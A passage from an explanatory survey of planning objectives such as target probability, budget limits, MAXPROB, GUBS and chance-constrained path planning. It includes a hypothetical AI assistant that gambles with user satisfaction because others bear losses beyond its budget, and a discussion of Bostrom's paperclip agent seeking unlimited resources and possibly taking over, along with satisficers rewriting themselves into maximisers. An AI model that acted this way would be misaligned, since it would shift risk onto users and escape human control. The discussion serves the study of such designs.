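| x to the power 5 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 0% |

Steeper penalties on shortfall protect the investor from ruin, but the investor never quite reaches the target, because the last bit of shortfall adds almost no penalty. Leaving the money in the bank would give about 77, so the investor with the steepest penalty takes very little risk.

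Krabichler and Wunsch's other fix is to set a floor on the investor's final wealth. The investor puts enough in the bank to guarantee part of the target and gambles with the rest. In the one-year example, where the investor starts with two-thirds of the target, guaranteeing half of the target would lower the chance of reaching all of it from 77% to 45%.

These probabilities also depend on continuous trading. When Krabichler and Wunsch simulated the ten-year strategy with weekly trades, it reached 100 in 47% of runs instead of 93%. With trading costs of 0.5%, it reached 100 in 1% of runs. The runs that missed ended at about 85 on average without costs and 88 with them. An investor who cared about the amount would therefore see a modest loss, even though the target objective counts almost every run with costs as a failure.

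### Switching between levels of risk

Near the end of an ice hockey match, a losing team often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which improves its chance of tying but also makes a heavier defeat more likely. Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, use this example to introduce a way to produce such behaviour with little computation and without adding the running total of reward to the state. Before the run, the planner computes several policies that take different amounts of risk and simulates each one to estimate the distribution of future reward from every state. At each step of the run, the agent subtracts the reward it has earned from the target, looks up which policy is most likely to earn the remainder, and takes that policy's next action.

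One test involved a driver delivering a pizza across a grid of 100 squares. An ordinary move costs 6 and advances the driver one square 80% of the time. A risky move costs 2 but usually fails, with a 9% chance of advancing one square and a 7% chance of advancing two. The average cost per square is 7.5 for ordinary moves and 8.7 for risky ones, so a driver who wanted the lowest average cost would never take a risk. The other test used a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Kane and Simmons compared switching with a single policy that maximises the expected return:

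| Test | Runs | Misses with one policy | Misses with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, easier target | 10,000 | 3,120 | 2,166 |
| Pizza, harder target | 10,000 | 6,285 | 3,844 |
| Model of Mario, target 30 | 1,000 | 228 | 187 |
| Model of Mario, target 100 | 1,000 | 919 | 738 |
| Actual Mario game, target 30 | 1,000 | 838 | 821 |

The gains are large when the planner's model is exact. In the actual game, the two methods' results differed in 197 of the 1,000 runs. Switching did better in 107 and worse in 90, a split that could easily be due to chance. With a target of 80, switching brought no improvement.

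Switching is not optimal in general, because each look-up is based on the agent following the chosen policy to the end, although the agent may switch again. For the pizza problem, Kane and Simmons also solved the augmented problem, with 30,000 states, and found no significant difference in results. Solving it took about 18 hours, while the simulations for their own method took 5 to 10 minutes per policy.

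The optimal policy for the augmented problem took more risky moves as the driver's costs approached the limit and returned to ordinary moves after the limit had passed. It returned to ordinary moves because Kane and Simmons had added a small reward for delivering the pizza late. Under a pure target objective, a driver who has missed the target has no reason to deliver the pizza.

### Agents that cannot lose more than they have

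Similar shifts in behaviour can appear without a target. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that maximises its expected total reward but has a limited budget. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends when it reaches zero. If a loss is larger than the remaining budget, the agent therefore loses only what it has left.

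They give the example of an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. It can give three kinds of answer, and in the last round, with a budget of 10, it values them as follows:

| Answer | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

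The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one because its objective penalizes a loss of 100 no more than a loss of 10. In the last round, it would make the same choice unless the budget exceeded 50.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's attitude to risk depends on its budget and the time remaining. With a large enough budget, it maximises the expected reward. With a small budget and little time left, it takes risks because it has almost nothing to lose. With a small budget and a long time left, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it going, because it would lose all later rewards if the run ended. In this last case, an assistant would ask for more detail until the user's satisfaction had grown.

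This objective has only one of the target objective's faults. It ignores how far losses exceed the budget, but it counts every extra point of gain. With a budget of 10, the agent would value plan B at 8.2 instead of −80.9, but it would choose plan C. An agent can therefore start gambling when it is behind simply because someone else bears losses beyond its budget.

Raising the penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help, since the agent would treat a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer can instead reward the outcomes of a different action, such as asking for more detail, provided the two actions share no outcomes. Planning over a longer period also makes the agent more careful.

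They also gave a small version of the problem to five language models released in 2024 and 2025. The model has $1 and chooses each round between a coin that always pays $1 and a coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With three rounds to play, starting with the gamble gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the safe coin. With ten rounds, the safe coin is the better start. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) made the better choice in both games, but chose the safe coin in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. The two non-reasoning models chose the safe coin in both games.

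Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, without statistical weight. The models were asked to maximise their expected returns and told that play stops when the money runs out, but they weren't told whether the player still owes the other $9. If the debt counts, the gamble is a bad choice, so the results partly reflect how each model read the rules.

### When only success counts

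Defenders of the target objective can reply that some payoffs are all or nothing. Xu and Mannor give the example of someone driving to the airport, for whom the average journey time matters less than whether they catch the plane. A team in a knockout match gains nothing from a larger winning margin, and a program may be judged only on whether it passes its tests. In Dubins and Savage's version of the gambling problem, as Shepp retells it, the player owes money to the mafia, who will kill anyone who does not repay in full. For that player, the 25 in hand has no value, and bold play is sensible.

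The reply holds only as far as the payoff is flat on both sides of the target. Missing the last flight of the day by a minute is as bad as missing it by an hour, but if flights leave every hour, a longer delay is worse. Similarly, a heavy defeat is worse than a narrow one if a football league uses goal difference to separate teams with equal points. An objective based only on the deadline also ignores other kinds of harm. A driver choosing between two safe roads may care only about catching the plane, but would not accept a 9% chance of a serious crash to raise the chance of catching it by one percentage point. The argument fails for retirement savings, because a pensioner with 95% of the planned sum is far better off than one with nothing.

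### A target that is itself uncertain

Xu and Mannor cite a 1996 result by Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi as a justification of the target objective from axioms about rational choice. Castagnoli and LiCalzi showed that an uncertain target turns the step into an ordinary utility function. If the target τ is random and independent of the return G, then

P(G ≥ τ) = E[F(G)], where F(x) = P(τ ≤ x)

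The function F gives the probability that a return of x is enough. With a known target, it jumps from 0 to 1, but with an uncertain one it rises gradually, so a higher return earns more credit and a near miss earns more than a distant one. Suppose the target in the opening example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20:

| Plan | Chance of success, target exactly 10 | Chance of success, target between 0 and 20 |
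|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.455 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Plan C is now clearly the best and plan B the worst. The uncertainty is often real, as when a driver doesn't know how long the queue at airport security will be.

However, both faults remain for returns outside the range of possible targets. A return of −1,000 counts the same as 0, and 1,000 the same as 20. A plan that returned 20 or −1,000 with equal probability would score 0.5 and beat plan A, although its average return is −490. If the target lay between 9.5 and 10, plan B would win again.

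The independence assumption can also fail. A storm that slows the traffic may delay the flight too, and the chance of success then depends on more than the return.

The result gives only limited support to the target objective. Every utility function that rises from 0 to 1 (with a suitable convention for its value at jumps) is the distribution function F of some random target, so a designer can describe almost any attitude to risk this way, as long as the utility is bounded. The axioms therefore support maximising some expected utility, but they give no particular reason to choose the step function that comes from a single known target.

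### Asking for more once the target is safe

Another reply is to keep the target and add a rule for breaking ties. Charnes and Kirby expected problems of this kind to have many optimal solutions, and a planner could choose the one with the highest average return without lowering the success probability. If rewards are never negative, for example, an agent that has reached the target can't fall back below it, so it can switch to maximising its expected return. An agent that can lose points has to keep enough in reserve to avoid finishing below the target. This rule doesn't change the choice among plans A, B and C, however, because their success probabilities differ.

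Xu and Mannor consider a stronger rule, which maximises the expected return among policies that reach the target with at least a given probability. If the required probability is 85%, this rule selects plan C. If it is 90%, plan C alone no longer qualifies. However, the best policy under this rule may be randomised, and tossing a coin to choose between plans B and C also succeeds 90% of the time. The coin toss has an average return of about 405, against 9.9 for plan A, so the rule selects it even though it loses 1,000 in 4.5% of runs. The rule restores credit for returns above the target but still ignores how badly the agent fails.

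Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, look for objectives that make an agent avoid poor outcomes while still seeking more reward. They want the optimal policy to maximise the expected reward once the running total exceeds some bound. If the objective is the expected return minus a multiple of the variance, the optimal policy instead minimises further reward once the total is high enough, because a higher total would add more to the variance penalty than to the expected return.

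Counting only deviations below the average does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 100 with equal probability and, after receiving 100, can raise it to 101. Doing so raises the average from 50 to 50.5, which puts 0 further below the average and increases the average squared shortfall from 1,250 to about 1,275. An agent that maximizes the average minus a tenth of this shortfall would gain 0.5 and lose about 2.5, so it refuses the extra point. Baier and colleagues prove that subtracting the average absolute deviation instead avoids such refusals if its weight is at most one half.

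Their simplest solution measures the shortfall from a fixed threshold t:

maximise over π: E(G) − λ × E(max(t − G, 0))

λ is the penalty for each point below t. Once the total passes t, the penalty can no longer apply, so the agent maximises its expected reward. Baier and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards, but the formula can also be applied to the three plans. With t = 10 and λ = 1, plan A scores 9.8, plan B −171.8 and plan C about 890.9. Plan B loses at every λ because it has the largest average shortfall, and plan A would beat plan C only if λ exceeded about 88,000.

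The computation resembles that for the target objective, because the planner adds the running total to the state until it reaches t. The largest test, on a protocol by which computers elect a leader, produced about 240 million states and took 40 minutes. Unlike with a pure target, however, the designer has to choose λ and so decide how much falling short matters. Krabichler and Wunsch's result shows that a proportional penalty would also fail to stop Browne's investor from risking everything. Baier and colleagues' method works equally well with steeper penalties, which a designer who fears ruin can use instead.

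## Small gains in probability at any cost

In many planning problems, the agent must reach a goal state, such as an airport or a mountain top, and every action has a cost. The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the agent seeks the policy with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal. This works if some policy is certain to reach the goal. But if every policy risks entering a dead end, from which the goal can't be reached, then every policy has infinite expected cost, and the agent can't use expected cost to choose between them.

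### When every plan has an infinite cost

Suppose each step has a cost of 1. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so a policy that enters one in 1% of runs and a policy that enters one in 99% of runs both have infinite expected cost. Comparing their expected costs therefore doesn't show which is better. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of climbing Mount Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death.

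If waiting in a dead end costs nothing, the expected cost can be finite but misleading. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, compares three policies:

| Policy | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5% | −0.9 |

Policy 3 starts with an action that has a cost of −1 and usually leads to the dead end, where the agent incurs no further cost. The policy has the lowest expected cost although it nearly always fails. This can also happen without negative costs, because an agent that fails on its first step incurs the cost of only that step.

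### Ignoring the cost

The MAXPROB criterion drops costs altogether and selects the policy with the highest probability of ever reaching the goal. Let p(s) be that highest probability from state s. It is 1 in a goal state, and in every other state

p(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

Value iteration starts with p = 1 in goal states and p = 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates the right-hand side for every state. After n rounds, p(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within n steps. This value never falls and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. The states where it stays at 0 are the dead ends.

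A rover is at the foot of a slope. On each attempt to climb, it reaches the top with probability 0.5, slides back to the foot with probability 0.4 and ends in a crater with probability 0.1. Its probability of reaching the top is 0.5 within one attempt, 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 within two and 0.78 within three, and it approaches 0.83 as the number of attempts allowed grows.

The starting values matter if the rover can also wait where it is. Waiting leaves p(s) unchanged, so a planner that started with a value of 1 at the foot would never lower it. Some faster methods have to start from such overestimates because they skip states that look poor even on an optimistic guess. Kolobov and colleagues therefore use a version that finds loops like this one and corrects their values. The planner also has to avoid waiting forever, because the equation gives waiting the same value as climbing.

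### The cheapest of the safest plans

Under MAXPROB, the agent has no reason to prefer a short road to an equally safe long one. The usual fix is to break ties by cost. This is called a lexicographic criterion because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter counts only when the first letters match.

Researchers disagree about what to count as cost. Kolobov and colleagues' version, iSSPUDE, and Teichteil-Königsbuch's both average cost over successful runs only. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, 90% of policy 1's runs reach the goal at a cost of 1 and another 5% at a cost of 2, so its average cost is (0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95, or about 1.05. Policy 2 costs 1 more in every run, so the criterion selects policy 1.

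To find the cheapest policy, Kolobov and colleagues first compute p(s) and discard every action that would lower it. They then replace each transition probability with

P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)/p(s)

which is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run eventually succeeds. For the rover, the chance of reaching the top on each attempt becomes 0.5/0.83 = 0.6, the chance of sliding back stays at 0.4, and the crater drops out. With the dead ends gone, an ordinary shortest-path method can finish the job.

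Averaging cost over successful runs ignores any cost the agent incurs before it fails. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, proposed minimum cost given maximum probability (MCMP), which also counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the agent can no longer succeed. Suppose two policies each reach the goal in 90% of runs. The first costs 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second costs 12 and 2. The average over successes favours the first policy (10 against 12), but MCMP favours the second, because its average cost over all runs is 11 against 19 for the first.

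### The long walk to the bridge

All of these versions let a tiny gain in probability outweigh any cost. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that for any cost L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is a problem in which a lexicographic planner incurs more than L in extra cost to raise its goal probability by less than δ. The proof uses two actions. One reaches the goal for certain at a cost above L + 1, and the other costs 1 and fails with a probability below δ. The planner chooses the first action because it compares costs only when goal probabilities are equal.

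Freire and Delgado illustrate this with a person who has to cross a river. The river is a grid with 100 rows and five columns, and the outer two columns are the banks. A waterfall at row 1 is a dead end, and a bridge crosses the river at row 100. The person starts on one bank at row 2 and wants to reach row 1 on the other. Steps on land and on the bridge always go as intended. In the water, each stroke either goes as intended or, with a probability that depends on the current, carries the swimmer one row towards the waterfall. Every move costs 1.

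Consider a person who walks up to some row and then swims straight across. A successful crossing from row y takes 2y + 1 moves however far the current carries the swimmer, because each row lost in the water saves a step on the far bank. The swimmer drowns if the current wins y − 1 times before three strokes succeed:

| Crossing at row | Moves if successful | Chance of drowning, 40% current | Chance of drowning, 80% current |
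|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 20 | 41 | 2 in a million | 18% |
| 30 | 61 | 5 in 10 billion | 3.7% |
| 50 | 101 | under 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.1% |
| 100 (bridge) | 201 | 0 | 0 |

A lexicographic planner walks to the bridge however strong the current is, which takes 201 moves. In the weaker current, crossing at the bridge instead of at row 30 takes 140 extra moves and prevents about one drowning in two billion crossings. Most people would walk some distance to avoid drowning, but the planner would choose the bridge however far away it was. In another version of the problem, the bridge is 10,000 metres away and the planner still goes there.

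The same thing happens when failure is much less serious. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes a traveller at home at 11 am who has to reach the airport by 11 pm. Leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving two hours later with probability 0.998, so a lexicographic planner leaves at once. *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* (Crispino, 2023) points out that such a planner would also pay any fare for a taxi that was slightly more reliable than the bus.

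### Putting a price on failure

One alternative is to assign a finite penalty D to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

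Charging D only in dead ends has an odd effect. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs 0.01 × (D + 1) and reaches the goal with probability 1%. The expected cost is 0.01 × (D + 1) + 0.99 × D = D + 0.01, so this state looks worse than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent give up anywhere for a payment of D. The lowest expected cost J(s) then satisfies

J(s) = min of D and min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

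where c(s, a) is the cost of the action. Every state now has a finite cost, and standard methods work again.

If D is large enough, the agent makes the same choices as a lexicographic planner, but how large it must be depends on the problem. In the weaker current, the bridge beats swimming from row 20 only if D is above about 72 million, because the bridge takes 160 more moves and removes a risk of about 2.2 in a million. Kolobov and colleagues found that a penalty of 500 was enough in all their test problems, and that solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster.

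A small penalty makes the agent give up. With D = 150, it abandons the crossing rather than walk 201 moves over a perfectly safe bridge. Freire and Delgado consider this a defect because they want any success to count for more than any failure. For the concert-goer, however, giving up is reasonable when the concert isn't worth the journey.

Discounting later costs also makes the total finite. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per move, being stuck forever costs 100, the walk over the bridge costs about 87, and a successful 41-move swim at row 20 costs about 34. The agent would therefore swim rather than use the bridge even if it drowned in more than three-quarters of attempts. Moving the factor closer to 1 makes the agent more careful, but there is no obvious way to choose how close it should be. Teichteil-Königsbuch also objects that discounting still includes costs after failure,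 so the agent can favor a low-cost dead end.

Another approach is to minimise cost under a chance constraint on failure. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, proposes this because policies that minimise the chance of failure may be too conservative. With a failure limit of 4%, a person crossing the stronger current could swim from row 30. Allowing some chance of failure can also serve aims other than lowering cost. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, require a minimum success probability and look for the strategy that can withstand the most disturbances, such as gusts of wind that push a drone off its path.

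### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado's own proposal is GUBS, short for "goals with utility-based semantics". It gives each run a utility that depends on its total cost C, plus a fixed bonus K if the run reaches the goal:

U = u(C) + K × (1 if the run reaches the goal, 0 otherwise)

The agent maximises the expected value of U. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between u_min and u_max. If K is greater than u_max − u_min, every successful run is better than every failed one, whatever their costs. The agent may still accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a much lower cost.

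The bonus also limits how much probability the agent will give up. Suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability p and a cheaper one with a lower probability p′. The agent can prefer the cheaper policy only if

p′/p > K/(u_max − u_min + K)

This follows from the case most favourable to the lower-cost policy, in which its successes have the lowest possible cost and the other policy's successes have the highest. If u ranges from 0 to 1 and K = 1, the lower-cost policy must be more than half as likely to succeed as the other to be preferred. With K above 89, an agent never gives up a 90% chance of success for an 89% chance, even if that would cut the cost from 1,000 to 1. The limit is the same in every problem, so a designer can set it in advance. Crispino shows that finite penalties and discounting offer no comparable guarantee.

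In their river experiments, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C). If the swimmer can only go straight across, the best place to cross the weaker current with a bonus of 1 is row 7, which takes 15 moves and carries a 5% chance of drowning. With a bonus of 30, the best row is 13, which takes 27 moves and carries a 0.06% chance. In the stronger current, the bridge is best with either bonus. Freire and Delgado's planner can also turn back or swim upstream, and with a bonus of 1 it reached the goal more than 96% of the time in every current they tried. GUBS therefore doesn't force the planner to use the bridge, but somebody still has to decide how bad drowning is when setting the bonus, and 1 is clearly too low if the swimmer is a person.

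The drawback of GUBS is that the best action depends on the cost so far, so the planner has to add that cost to the state. With a bonus of 1, a person who has just started would accept a drowning risk of about 6% to cross in 27 moves instead of 201. Someone who had already wasted 200 moves and returned to the start would accept a risk of only about one in seven billion, because u is so flat at such high costs that saving 174 moves barely changes it.

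Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that with an exponential u there is always a cost level beyond which the best policy maximises the goal probability and uses cost only to break ties. An agent whose past cost exceeds that level will therefore again accept any additional cost for a tiny gain in probability. The result helps with computation, because the planner needs separate actions for different past costs only up to that level, but the table of actions can still be very large. Freire and colleagues found that policies that ignore some differences in past cost need less memory and perform only slightly worse. Crispino and colleagues avoid the table by planning one action at a time.

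### An agent that is never quite sure

A well-known argument about advanced AI relies on the same preference for tiny gains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI gains nothing from making more, but it can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to count again, build better instruments and acquire the resources to do so.

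The argument has four premises: the agent maximises only the probability of success; it never becomes completely certain of success; some available action would always reduce the remaining doubt; and extra resources, such as sensors, computers or guards, help it take such actions. If all four hold, a bounded goal leads to an unlimited demand for resources, even though each addition brings a smaller gain than the last.

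The most direct objection is that an agent penalized for effort will eventually stop. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of failure and each check halves that chance. The first four checks raise the probability of success by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.06 percentage points. If the penalty for each check is equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, the agent stops after three. A lexicographic agent would never stop, because it ignores penalties whenever the probabilities differ. The objection therefore works only if the agent weighs penalties against probability, and it covers only the resources that are penalized. For example, an agent penalized for using electricity but not land has no reason to limit the land it occupies.

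The agent may also run out of useful options. In the planner's model of the river problem, the bridge is perfectly safe, so the planner has nothing to gain from buying a life jacket. A task with a deadline leaves little time for repeated checks. Seizing resources can even lower the chance of success. A reader replying to *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) suggested that an agent might prefer modest requests because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition. This protects people only while their opposition has a real chance of stopping the agent.

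Armstrong's essay concerns a different kind of agent with a modest goal, a satisficer, which aims only for a set level of expected utility. If that level is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its level by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser of the same utility does at least as well on average, so it would reach the level whenever the satisficer would.

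This shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If its present plan already reaches the level, it is indifferent. Another reader gave a case in which it does have a reason to change. A game-show contestant wants an expected nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect 9, so becoming a maximiser would let her reach her level. But she could also reach it by deciding before the toss to refuse the nine and keeping to that decision, so the example depends on her making each choice separately.

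### Aiming for an average

Another option is to give the agent both an upper and a lower limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that keep their expected totals inside a chosen set, called an aspiration. A shopper's aspiration, for example, might be to buy a total of ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. If the set has an upper limit, the agent has a reason not to become a maximiser, because doing so could push its expected total above that limit.

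The agent updates its aspiration, the expected total it aims for, at each step. Suppose the target for a single quantity is exactly 10, and that taking a chosen action and then following one of two reference policies would give an expected total of 0 or 40. The target is a quarter of the way from 0 to 40, so in the next state the agent aims for the point a quarter of the way from the first policy's expected total there to the second's. The gain from the current step plus the new target then averages exactly 10. If no single action suits the target, the agent chooses at random among several, with probabilities that make the expected total match it. Planning time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

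Because the agent is not maximising anything, many policies usually meet its aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions. Quantilizers, an earlier design, avoid maximisation by choosing at random among the best few per cent of a given range of actions.

An agent with an aspiration for the expected number of paperclips has no motive to recount them endlessly, because greater certainty doesn't bring the average closer to the target. But because only the average matters, the agent may still be unlikely to make the intended number. An average of 10 could come from a coin toss between 0 and 20 paperclips, or from a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹. The agent may also seize land or computers if the aspiration doesn't mention them, so its safety depends heavily on extra rules for choosing cautious actions, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic.

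## Planning a path under a limit on the chance of failure

A planner with a chance constraint searches for the plan that minimizes its objective function while keeping the probability of failure within a small limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a passenger in an automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing part of this itinerary but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

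In the simplest version of the problem, the planner chooses the whole path before departure. Wind, currents and sensor errors push the vehicle off this path, so the planner has to leave a margin around every obstacle. Replanning on the way can reduce the margins but needs more complicated methods.

### The margin for one step

Suppose a vehicle passes a wall at a planned distance d. Its position error in the direction of the wall has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The vehicle hits the wall if the error is larger than d, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This probability is at most δ exactly when

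d ≥ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

With a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a limit of 1%, the vehicle has to stay 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 m away. Stricter limits need wider margins:

| Violation limit | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 m |
| 0.1% | 1.55 m |
| 0.05% | 1.65 m |
| 0.01% | 1.86 m |
| 0.0001% | 2.38 m |

The last limit is 10,000 times stricter than the first, but the margin only doubles, because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution.

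If the vehicle's motion is linear, the disturbances add up in the same way on every path, so the planner can calculate the standard deviation σ in advance. For example, if each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, σ is 0.5 m after 25 steps. The planner can then enlarge the obstacles by the resulting margins and plan as if nothing were random.

### One limit for many steps

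The passenger cares about the risk of the whole flight, and a limit on that risk is a joint chance constraint. If the vehicle takes 20 steps to pass the wall and the limit for the whole run is 1%, the planner can use Boole's inequality (the union bound) to give each step a limit of 0.05%. The margin then grows from 1.16 m to 1.65 m.

The share of the 1% limit that this plan uses depends on how violations at different steps are related. If no run can have more than one, the total risk is exactly 1%. If the steps are independent, it is 0.995%, so the bound is almost exact. But if the error comes from a badly calibrated sensor and stays the same throughout the run, a vehicle that hits the wall at one step would hit it at every step, and the total risk is only 0.05%. The plan then leaves 95% of the allowed risk unused, and a margin of 1.16 m would have been enough to meet the limit.

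Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to lie near the favourable end, because a collision at one time step doesn't usually imply collisions at others. That is plausible when the steps are far apart, but when they are close together, a vehicle that is off course at one step will still be off course at the next.

### Spending the risk where it helps most

An equal split is also wasteful when the vehicle is near an obstacle for only part of the run. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare the planner to a racing driver, who gains time by cutting close to the wall at a corner but gains nothing by doing so on a straight. A good driver would therefore save the risk for the corners. Their method, iterative risk allocation, does this in five steps:

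1. Give every time step an equal share of the limit.
2. Convert the shares into margins and find the best path that respects them.
3. Wherever the path stays clear of the margin, reduce that step's share towards the risk the path actually takes there.
4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
5. Plan again with the new margins, and repeat until the path stops improving.

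Suppose the vehicle is close to the wall in two of the 20 steps and far from everything in the other 18, where its risk is practically zero. If each round removes 70% of the unused risk, the first round cuts each of the 18 shares from 0.05% to 0.015% and raises each of the other two to 0.365%. The margin at the wall falls from 1.65 m to 1.34 m. After many rounds, the two steps near the wall have almost 0.5% each and the margin approaches 1.29 m.

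No round can make the plan worse, because the old path still satisfies the constraints after step 3 and step 4 only shrinks some margins. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, also prove that finding the best split is a convex problem if the motion is linear, the errors are normal, the cost is convex, the limit is at most 50% and there are no obstacles to steer around. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Their method can still stop before it finds that plan, because it has no risk left to move once the path touches every margin. On 237 random problems, however, it reached an average cost of 0.0906 in 0.33 seconds, while 300 rounds of a standard method that does converge to the optimum reached 0.0978 in 26 seconds.

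The 2008 technical report tested the method on an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle should stay as low as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom in 20 steps:

| Method | Average planned height | True chance of hitting the bottom | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal bound | 99.3 m | under 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
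| Planning with 20 simulated runs | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

The ellipsoidal bound is older and much cruder than Boole's inequality as a way to turn a joint limit into margins, so the first two rows overstate the gain from moving risk between steps. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) directly compared an equal split of the risk with iterative allocation. The true risk was far below the allocated risk under the equal split, but nearly matched it throughout the run under iterative allocation.

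Equal and optimal splits both leave the double counting in place, as *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) notes in its work on electricity grids. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) found a better trade-off between cost and safety by working directly with the joint probability.

### Measuring the risk by simulation

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, showed how large the error can become when a planner checks many points along a path. They planned paths with a target collision probability of 1% and roughly 70 to 110 checkpoints, then compared the probability found by simulation with three common estimates:

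| Robot | Simulation | Adding the risks | Treating checkpoints as independent | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, controls its velocity | 1.01% | 22.67% | 20.35% | 2.04% |
| Three dimensions, controls its acceleration | 0.66% | 12.26% | 11.68% | 0.59% |

The conditional estimate multiplies the chances of passing each checkpoint given that the robot passed the one before. It is much closer, but in the second row it is slightly too low, so a planner using it could break the limit. Adding the risks never underestimates the risk of a collision at the checkpoints if the planner calculates each checkpoint's risk correctly, but it leaves out collisions between checkpoints.

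Adding checkpoints makes the first two estimates worse. Every checkpoint has at least some small risk, so as their number increases, the sum grows without bound and the estimate that assumes independence approaches 100%. Simplifying the shapes of the obstacles also causes part of the error in the table.

Janson and colleagues instead run the simulation inside the planner. The planner enlarges all obstacles by some amount, finds a path with an ordinary planning method, and uses simulation to estimate how often the robot would collide while following it. It then enlarges the obstacles further if the collision rate is above the limit and shrinks them if the rate is below it. Each round halves the range of enlargements still to consider.

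Collisions are rare, so estimating a 1% risk to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 ordinary simulated runs. Janson and colleagues used two statistical techniques and needed only about 1,700 to 3,000 runs for the whole search. The first, importance sampling, pushes the simulated robot towards the obstacles and gives each collision less weight to correct for the push. If the push makes a certain collision 50 times as likely, that collision counts as one-fiftieth of a run. The second, control variates, uses the crude sum of risks. The sum is wrong as an estimate, but its random fluctuations have a correlation of about 0.8 with those of the true collision count, so subtracting them removes about 64% of the variance.

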